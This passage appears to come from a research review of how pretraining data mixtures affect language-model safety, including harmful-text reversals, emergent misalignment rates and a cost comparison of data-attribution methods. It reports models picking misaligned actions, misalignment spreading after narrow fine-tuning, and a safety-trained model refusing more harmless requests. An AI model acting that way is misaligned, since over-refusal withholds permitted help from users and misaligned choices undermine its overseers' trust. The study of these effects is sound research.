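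The safety-text copy gained this protection but also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the models' replies were. Each comparison used three seeds, which varied the post-training and evaluation but not the pretraining checkpoint.

### When harmful text helps

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the share of pretraining text from the forum 4chan between 0% and 20%. As expected, more of this text made the models more toxic without any intervention. But after prompting or steering to reduce toxicity, a model trained with 10% 4chan text was less toxic than one trained on clean data.

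*Alignment Pretraining* found a similar reversal. Training on text about misaligned AI made the base model choose misaligned actions more often on one set of questions. After post-training, however, that model chose them less often than the model trained on ordinary text. One explanation is that a model must learn to represent bad behaviour before post-training can teach it to avoid that behaviour.

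This doesn't make harmful text safe to add. Askin and colleagues raised the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, using an artificial language they built. On the hardest task, the rate at which misalignment spread to other areas after narrow fine-tuning rose from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%.

### How the methods compare

The costs below come from different models and data sets, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

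| Method | What it needs | Example of cost | Use on pretraining text | Checked by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior covariance | Hundreds of sampled networks and their losses on the data | About 2,000 B200-hours for 74,508 preference pairs | Yes, to study a network's internal structure | Yes, on a reward model |
| Influence functions | Gradients and an approximate Hessian | 1,161 seconds for 1,000 examples | Yes, to study predictions | Yes, for emergent misalignment |
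| Internal directions | A direction for the behaviour and activations on each example | 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, or $30 for 378,000 preference pairs | Yes, by Vetter and colleagues | Yes for fine-tuning and preference data, no for pretraining |
| Text classifier or judge model | A definition of harmful text | $500 for 378,000 preference pairs | Yes, to filter documents | Yes, with mixed results |
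| Regression on small training runs | Many small models trained on different mixtures | Less than 2% of one larger run for 18 small runs | Yes, for loss and capabilities | Yes, for loss and capabilities |
| Controlled pretraining | A new model for every mixture | 20,000 H100-hours for one 6.9-billion-parameter model | Yes, for safety behaviour | The method is itself retraining |

Searching a large collection with internal directions takes the least computation, but it favours text that resembles the behaviour. Covariances and influence functions don't depend on that resemblance, but need much more computation, and nobody has shown that they find the text responsible for a harmful behaviour in a pretraining mixture. Controlled pretraining gives the clearest answer, but only for the mixtures researchers test.

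### Known answers for testing an audit

An auditor could use the controlled experiments to test the posterior covariance, by estimating the sensitivities from the original model and comparing them with the published results. The experiment by Lu and colleagues is the best place to start because its model is small. Training on one 500-million-token source should take only a few hours on a single H100, so the auditor could repeat the experiment with more seeds.

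The first task would be to predict, from the shared checkpoint, which of the six sources best protects refusal during preference training. The auditor should find little difference between sources in refusal after supervised fine-tuning, but a clear advantage for safety text after preference training. Web text and mathematics are useful controls, because a method that finds strong protection from every source would fail the task.

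The experiment is less useful for checking predicted effect sizes. When the safety text equalled 1.02% of the earlier training data, it gave 9.1 points of protection. At 0.099%, using a later checkpoint, it gave 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. If protection were proportional to dose, the smaller dose would give 0.9 points, but the measurement is too noisy to distinguish that from 3.0.

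*Alignment Pretraining* reports a larger effect, and its models and data are public. Each of its questions has two fixed options, so the auditor could use the gap between their log-probabilities as a smooth score. If the auditor starts from the model trained on ordinary text, the covariance should show that text about aligned AI lowers the rate of misaligned choices far more than text about misaligned AI raises it. The size of the change would again be a poor test, because a fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large for a linear method to predict accurately.

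The same models provide a harder test. For text about misaligned AI, the sensitivity should be positive or near zero in the base model and negative after post-training. The auditor should first repeat the training runs to confirm that this reversal is real, then check whether the two-stage covariance predicts it.
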